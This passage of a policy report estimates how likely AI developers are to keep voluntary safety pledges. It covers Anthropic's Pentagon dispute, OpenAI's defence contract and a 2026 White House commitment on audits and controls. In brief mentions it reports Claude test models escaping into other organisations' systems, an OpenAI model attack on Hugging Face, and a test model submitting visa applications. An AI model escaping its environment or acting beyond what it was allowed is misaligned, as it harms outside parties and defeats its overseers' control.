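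With so little coverage, few people had a chance to react, so the study is better evidence that broken promises are unlikely to be detected than that the penalty after detection is small. The media were also more likely to report an outcome if the company had disclosed it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's summary. A list of targets and due dates would have revealed most of the disappearances with almost no effort. There will be many more targets to check, since 84 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, according to *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026).

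### Learning from what a company does

Once the observer knows whether a company has kept an item in its pledge, they can update as they did on the pledge itself, by comparing how often sincere and insincere developers would keep that item. The following numbers are again assumed, and start from the 42 percent chance that a company was sincere after it pledged under pressure.

| | Cheap item | Expensive item |
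|---|---|---|
| Sincere developers that keep it | 99% | 70% |
| Insincere developers that keep it | 95% | 10% |
| Chance that a developer is sincere if it keeps the item | 43% | 84% |
| Chance that it is sincere if it breaks the item | 13% | 19% |

Keeping an easy item barely changes the estimate. Keeping ten would raise it only to about 52 percent, and less in practice, because one competent compliance officer could handle all ten. Breaking an easy item is much more informative, since a developer that meant its pledge would rarely do so. Keeping a demanding item is strong evidence of sincerity, provided that the developer expected to lose by it and no court would have forced it to comply.

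### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tests this reasoning. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the sequence of events, which is largely undisputed.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

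On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

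Anthropic had an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million, but the wider ban put much more revenue at risk. The company told the court that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with a federal agency.

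The eventual loss is probably smaller than that forecast. Anthropic had a legal reason to emphasise the damage, and a judge suspended the measures on 26 March. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's share prospectus included that warning, but companies list even remote dangers in such documents. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's also covers human extinction. The loss expected in February matters more for judging sincerity than the eventual loss, however, and Hegseth had spelled out the threat before Anthropic refused.

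The courts have split because the department used two different laws:

- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.
- In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found that Anthropic's refusal made the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

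Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the second ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar Claude's use in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the rehearing.

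### Other reasons to refuse

Refusing also brought Anthropic some benefits. After OpenAI made its own deal with the department, some ChatGPT users cancelled their accounts and moved to Claude, which rose to number one in Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case* file shows that employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Their admiration helps Anthropic compete for a small number of researchers, and giving in would have risked losing some of its own staff.

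An insincere company might therefore have refused as well. But Anthropic could not have known in February that Claude would top the App Store, and it was doubtful that new consumer subscriptions would make up for billions of dollars from businesses. Suppose the prospect of good publicity raises the share of insincere developers that would refuse from 10 to 30 percent. The refusal would then raise the chance that the developer is sincere from 42 percent to 63 percent, instead of to 84 percent. That is still a far larger increase than an item that is easy to keep could produce.

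The refusal may also have been partly a bargaining position. The two sides kept exchanging drafts, and on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, one of his under secretaries wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". But Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which a company bluffing to save its contract would have been less likely to do.

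The two limits were terms Anthropic set for a customer, so refusing to drop them is not quite the same as keeping a promise about how it runs itself. In the same week that it held to these limits, Anthropic removed the general promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The refusal is good evidence that its leaders care about autonomous weapons and surveillance, but weaker evidence that Anthropic would keep a promise that slowed its research.

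### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its deal with the department on 28 February, the day after Anthropic's deadline. It changed the terms within days, after criticism from users and its employees. According to a 2 March update in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the new wording rules out domestic surveillance of Americans, and intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Altman conceding that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

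| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's amended terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | OpenAI says its safeguards, the contract and existing law together prevent this |
| What the developer can see | Not how the department uses Claude | OpenAI says its staff will be "in the loop" |

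OpenAI's surveillance clause is broader than Anthropic's in that it isn't limited to mass surveillance. But it prohibits only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, and it begins with the words "consistent with applicable laws". The department could argue that the clause doesn't cover information about Americans that it collected while looking for something else. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), OpenAI published only some of the revised language, and the two sides had not yet signed it on 3 March. An observer should therefore save the published wording and mark the rest as unknown.

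The amendment is weak evidence of whether OpenAI is sincere, since the company made it under pressure from customers and staff and the department agreed to it. It does suggest that customers and staff can push OpenAI towards stricter terms within days. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation. This earned it some goodwill and required little sacrifice, though criticising a customer's decision carried some risk.

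OpenAI may be better placed than Anthropic to notice a violation. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, and it could not enforce them technically or read the department's requests to Claude. OpenAI says its models will run only in the cloud and that its own personnel will be involved. If that allows OpenAI to detect misuse, outsiders would still depend on the company to tell them.

### What insiders can add

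Auditors, whistleblowers and compliance reviewers can see many of the items that outsiders must mark as unknown. The more likely they were to find a breach, the more their silence should reassure an observer. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a developer has broken a promise. If an audit would catch four breaches in five, a clean audit lowers that chance to about 8 percent. If employees would expose one breach in five, their silence lowers it only to about 26 percent.

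An auditor can compare test logs with release dates and ask to see the cases in which a safety team objected. In 2026, auditors mostly need the developer's consent for this access, which OpenAI and Anthropic have given to some outside evaluators, but Illinois will require audits starting in January 2027. Before relying on an audit, an observer should find out who chose and paid the auditor, what the auditor was allowed to see, and whether it could publish without the developer's approval. Facebook had an outside privacy assessor for years, but according to the FTC, apps were still collecting data about users' friends during that time.

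Whistleblowers can reveal things that no auditor thought to look for, including a manager's reasons for a decision. But SB 53 protects only some whistleblowers. An engineer may also not know that the company made a pledge, so developers should tell staff which pledges apply to their work. A single complaint can be mistaken, and it is stronger evidence if documents or a second person support it.

Compliance reviews check only whether the company followed its own procedures. Anthropic plans an outside review of this kind about once a year. A reviewer can confirm that a committee met and signed the right form, but not necessarily that it took the risk seriously. Boeing had a compliance programme throughout its agreement with prosecutors, but they faulted the programme for not covering enough of the work in the factory.

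Some items will stay hidden from the public even if all of these people do their jobs:

- How military and intelligence agencies use a model on classified systems.
- How well a developer protects its weights, since publishing the details would help thieves.
- What a developer does with a model internally before anyone outside knows that the model exists.
- Whether directors approved a release because they thought it was safe or because a rival was about to launch.
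- What the developer would have done if it had never made the pledge.

For these items, an observer has to rely on the estimate of how much a breach would harm the company, adjusted for a low chance of detection. The best additional evidence is usually a specific statement from someone with access who would be in serious trouble if it were false. An executive's sworn testimony that no one shortened a test is stronger evidence than a blog post about the company's commitment to testing.

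## A full assessment: the White House commitments of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. It is a good case for a full assessment because the six rivals signed the same text and have since agreed to deadlines only weeks away.

### The text

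The companies promised four "layers of controls and audits" for their most capable models. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reproduces or closely paraphrases the wording, which contained no dates. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed to the dates below when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

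| Layer | What each company promised | What the text leaves open | Date added in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure they don't hack or access systems in unintended ways | How much monitoring is enough | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Empower a team to check that the controls work and problems get fixed | Whether the team can stop a release | Form it by 31 December |
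| Outside assessment | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Who counts as independent, and whether the public sees the findings | Hire an auditor by 31 December |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and ensure problems get fixed | How soon a company has to fix a problem | "Aim to" meet by 31 January |

On paper, the pledge is firmer than most of the companies' own policies. It has no end date, and the companies wrote that they were committed to the four layers whether or not a law required them. Unlike some of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's own safeguards, it doesn't depend on what rivals do. But the pledge is so vague that a company hardly needs an exception, because it can release a model with a known fault and say it is still fixing it.

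The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They will therefore help decide which controls count as "robust", and nobody outside the group has to approve their decision.

The gap in the third layer is probably the most serious. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the companies never defined who may carry out an assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls, or pay for a review so narrow that it misses the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but she is right that the text omits both points.

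The December dates help, but their order is odd, since each company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards for the auditor to check. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, as Stan notes, so the board committee could review compliance before any audit exists. The committee's date is also the least firm. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement in which the companies "will aim to" hold that meeting but "committed to" having the standards in place.

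### The weeks before the signing

The companies were under several kinds of pressure in the six weeks before they signed:

- In August, 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI about its models' attack on Hugging Face.
- By late September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Meta had disclosed a similar incident, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
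- On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk.
- On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.
- On 29 September, hours before the pledge became public, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the attack. The same day, California served OpenAI with a subpoena.

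Anthropic and OpenAI also had a financial reason to look responsible that week. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that Anthropic's share prospectus had just leaked and that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

The threat of a federal law was weaker. On the day of the signing, Trump promised not to restrict AI development, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus in Congress "elusive". In June, two representatives had drafted a bipartisan AI bill, and in the same week OpenAI had published a blueprint for a federal framework that would build on recent and pending state laws (Khan, 2026, *Markup*).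 OpenAI signed a voluntary promise after publicly asking for something closer to a law, which makes its signature even less revealing.

Signing mostly earned companies the president's goodwill and gave them an answer to bad headlines, with almost no downside. It did not end California's investigation or any lawsuit. Refusing would have been awkward for any of the companies involved, especially Anthropic, which was still in court with the government. A reasonable estimate is that an insincere developer in that position had a 95 percent chance of signing, compared with 97 percent for a sincere one, since a few careful companies might refuse to sign anything so loosely worded.

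Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps in some form or had promised them before. All of the six companies except xAI had made the 2023 White House commitments, which included testing by outsiders.

Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop AI models and signed in 2023, did not sign this time. Their absence is evidence about them only if the White House offered them the text and they turned it down. Even then, its significance would depend on their reasons, since a company might refuse because it thought the wording too weak or because it wanted no auditor. Without that information, there is no basis for trusting either company less than the six that signed.

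### What a breach would cost

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the pledge. "Morally binding" was Trump's own phrase. In practice he can waive the pledge, because the companies made it to him and his displeasure is the most immediate penalty. He also has a reason to be lenient. Basu describes him as increasingly treating American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and publicly criticizing OpenAI or Google would undercut that legacy.

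Companies that break these commitments face some legal risk, mostly indirect. Breaking a promise about the future is seldom deceptive in itself, but the December deadlines will push companies to make claims about the present. If a company announces in January that it has an independent auditor and minimum standards, and it doesn't, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state could sue it for deception. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that oversees the agreement, so he would almost certainly notice such a claim, but he would also be suing over his own task force's agreement.

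Investors could sue over the same false claim if they lost money by relying on it. This matters most for signatories with publicly traded shares, which have included Anthropic since November. A claim of "robust internal controls" is probably too general to support such a case, but a claim to have hired a particular firm on a particular date is specific enough.

State AI laws cover only parts of the pledge. If a developer copies one of its promises into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, breaking that promise violates the law. Otherwise the state laws mostly concern disasters, and most failures of internal monitoring would fall far short of one. All the current US bills on frontier models that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares have the same focus. Illinois's audit law comes closest to covering the pledge. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the companies'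 deadline for hiring an auditor, so the promise to hire one adds little to what developers covered by that law would have to do anyway.

Duball also describes a class action brought against OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face attack. Suits like this make accidents more expensive, which gives developers some reason to fix dangerous faults whether or not they have promised to.

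Signing together does little to reduce what a company gains by breaking the commitments. If all six companies pay for auditors, none is at a disadvantage. But a company that delays a model to fix a fault can't expect its rivals to wait. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said developers were "moving together as one", but each company promised only to fix its own faults, and nothing in the text requires it to pause when another does. Signing together may even reduce the damage to a company's reputation if it is caught ignoring its auditor, because it can suggest that everyone does the same.

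### What had happened by December

The White House stayed involved after the signing, which counts in the pledge's favour. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the FTC chairman (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force then told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Seven weeks later it met the companies again and obtained the dates.

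Short and Toffel found that factories kept their promises more often under continuing surveillance than under a threat. A task force that keeps asking questions is a weak form of surveillance, but it may not last. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, describes the task force's job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", and the winning faction could decide that the pledge has served its purpose. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, already presented the signing as companies "accepting responsibility", while Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg both called it a start.

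The companies had taken some related steps by early December, though few were clearly a result of the pledge.

| Signatory | Related steps | Did the pledge prompt them? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Gave outside evaluators access much like an employee's; delayed training its next model | Probably not the delay, which goes beyond anything in the text |
| OpenAI | Described offline training, safety cases and new reviews | Unclear, since California and its own accidents pushed the same way |
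| Google | Had a published safety framework | No, the framework is older |
| Meta | Had a published safety framework | No, the framework is older |
| Nvidia | Had a published safety framework | No, the framework is older |
| SpaceX, which now owns xAI | Had a published safety framework, finished late | No, the framework is older |

All six also accepted the December dates. The companies' September wording of the third layer required only an "evaluator," so Anthropic's evaluators may already satisfy it. For every signatory, an observer should mark the hiring of an auditor as unknown until the company names the firm and says what the firm will examine.

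### Choosing the base rates

The forecasts cover one cheap item and one costly item, each for a single signatory picked at random.

1. The company hires an outside auditor or evaluator by 31 December 2026.
2. If an auditor finds a serious fault in a model by the end of 2027, and fixing it would delay the release by two months, the company fixes it first.

The second item needs a standard that the text doesn't provide. Releasing the model and repairing it afterwards counts here as a breach, because otherwise the promise would require almost nothing.

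The best comparison for the first item is the 2024 Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, which also had a date, a government audience and one easily checked result. Five of the present six companies made that promise. Four of those five kept it on time, a base rate of 80 percent. The exception was xAI, whose draft covered only future models. Five companies are a tiny sample, and some had written their frameworks before making the promise.

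No good base rate exists for the second item. The success rate of more than 80 percent for merger remedies is far too high to use here, because it comes mostly from sales of businesses under legally binding orders. The 2023 White House commitments involved many of the same companies and carried no penalties. Average scores on those commitments were 35 percent for attacking models to find flaws, 34 percent for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and about 20 percent for protecting model weights. These three demanded the most effort or openness about weaknesses, and their mean score is about 30 percent. That estimate could be too low, since the scores measured disclosure, or too high, since none of those promises required a company to give up two months of sales.

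### Two forecasts

An insincere signatory keeps an item if breaking it would cost more than it would bring in. The inputs below are assumptions, in millions of dollars, for the developer used earlier, which has $20 billion in annual sales.

| Input | Hire an auditor | Fix a costly fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a breach (G) | 5 | 100 |
| Chance that outsiders detect it (d) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Chance of enforcement (e) | 0 | 0.2 |
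| Legal penalty (F) | 0 | 20 |
| Loss of reputation and goodwill (R) | 20 | 100 |
| Automatic loss (C) | 0 | 0 |
| Expected cost of a breach | 16 | 31.2 |

Most companies, even insincere ones, will probably hire an auditor, because that is easier than explaining to the White House why they haven't. The estimate is 90 percent rather than higher because the companies had only four weeks, over the holidays, to agree on terms.

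Ignoring the costly fault, by contrast, gains the company $100 million, as skipping the tests did in the earlier example, and costs it only about $31 million on average, so an insincere company would normally release the model. Its estimated chance of holding the model back is 15 percent, which allows for cases in which it is sure someone will leak the finding. The estimate for a sincere company is only 65 percent, because competition can defeat an honest intention, as it did with Anthropic's promise to pause.

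The updating formula supplies the rest. The 40 percent prior is the one used in the earlier examples, and no measurement supports it.

| Step | Hire an auditor | Fix a costly fault |
|---|---|---|
| Prior chance that the company is sincere | 40% | 40% |
| Sincere companies that sign | 97% | 97% |
| Insincere companies that sign | 95% | 95% |
| Chance that a signatory is sincere | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Sincere signatories that keep the item | 95% | 65% |
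| Insincere signatories that keep it | 90% | 15% |
| Estimate from these inputs | 92% | 35% |
| Base rate | 80% | 30% |
| Forecast (midpoint of the last two) | 86% | 33% |

Signing changed the estimated chance that a company is sincere by half a percentage point. The forecasts depend almost entirely on how much a company gives up to keep each commitment and who is checking whether it does.

The 86 percent chance of hiring an auditor on time is for one company. If the six companies decided independently, the chance that all of them would do so would be only 40 percent. Their decisions are not independent, because the same task force is pressing them all, so the real figure is somewhere between 40 and 86 percent. It would therefore not be very surprising if one company missed the date. Missing it would still lower the chance that the company is sincere from about 40 to 25 percent, while meeting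 it would raise that chance only to 42 percent.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Range for hiring an auditor | Forecast | Range for fixing a costly fault | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior chance of sincerity | 20–70% | 86–87% | 20–70% | 28–40% |
| Insincere companies that sign | 60–100% | 86% | 60–100% | 32–35% |
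| Sincere signatories that keep the item | 80–99% | 83–87% | 40–85% | 28–37% |
| Insincere signatories that keep it | 60–98% | 77–88% | 5–60% | 30–46% |
| Base rate | 62.5–100% | 77–96% | 17–61% | 26–48% |

The base rate matters most for both items, partly because it makes up half of each forecast. Its range is wide because the comparison cases give different rates. For the auditor, the low end is based on all 16 companies that promised frameworks in Seoul, ten of which had published one by late 2025, and the high end comes from treating xAI's draft as good enough. For the costly fault, the low end is the share of online advertisers still fully bound by their privacy principles after two years (2 of 12). The high end comes from corporate emissions targets, of which companies met about 61 percent even when every target that disappeared is counted as a failure.

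The conduct of insincere companies comes second, and governments can change it, unlike the base rate. If the companies had to publish their auditors' findings, detection would be almost certain, and the expected cost of ignoring a fault would rise from $31 million to $104 million, just above the gain. Sixty percent of insincere companies would then fix the fault, which would raise the forecast from 33 to 46 percent. Doubling the legal penalty instead would add about $1 million to the expected cost. An observer who can ask the task force for only one amendment should ask it to require publication of the auditors' findings.

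Whether the companies meant their commitments matters less, though that question dominated the coverage. Raising the prior probability that they did from 20 to 70 percent changes the forecast for the costly case by only 12 percentage points.

### The case for other figures

An optimist could point out that AI companies had already accepted delays of this kind in 2026. OpenAI twice paused some of its training and Anthropic put off pretraining for at least six weeks, though neither was under a court order to do so. The task force has also followed up more than most voluntary schemes do. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the pledge in many ways a positive step, and the regular meetings it sets up could turn vague terms into shared standards. Someone persuaded by this might assume that 85 percent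 of sincere companies and 35 percent of insincere ones would fix the fault, with a base rate of 50 percent. The forecast would then be 53 percent.

A pessimist would reply that OpenAI paused after losing control of its own models, whereas a fault that appears only in an auditor's report is much easier to argue about. Managers can dispute its seriousness, narrow the next review or hire another auditor. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he doubted the wisdom of putting "so much faith in self-policing" when the consequences of failures will keep growing. If 50 percent of sincere companies and 5 percent of insincere ones fix the fault, and the base rate is 15 percent, the forecast falls to 19 percent.

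The pessimist has the better argument about audits, because the companies choose and pay the auditors and can keep their findings private, but the optimist can point to delays that actually happened. For now, one third is a fair figure between their positions. It should rise if a signatory publishes a report in which its auditor criticises it, and fall if the January deadline passes and nobody can say what the minimum standards are.

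The disagreement about hiring an auditor is narrower. The case for 95 percent is that the companies accepted the date less than a month in advance, presumably knowing whether they could meet it. The case for 75 percent is that nobody has to announce the contract, and a company still negotiating on 31 December can say it has "selected" a firm. An observer should decide before that date whether to count a selection, which doesn't qualify under the wording the White House published.
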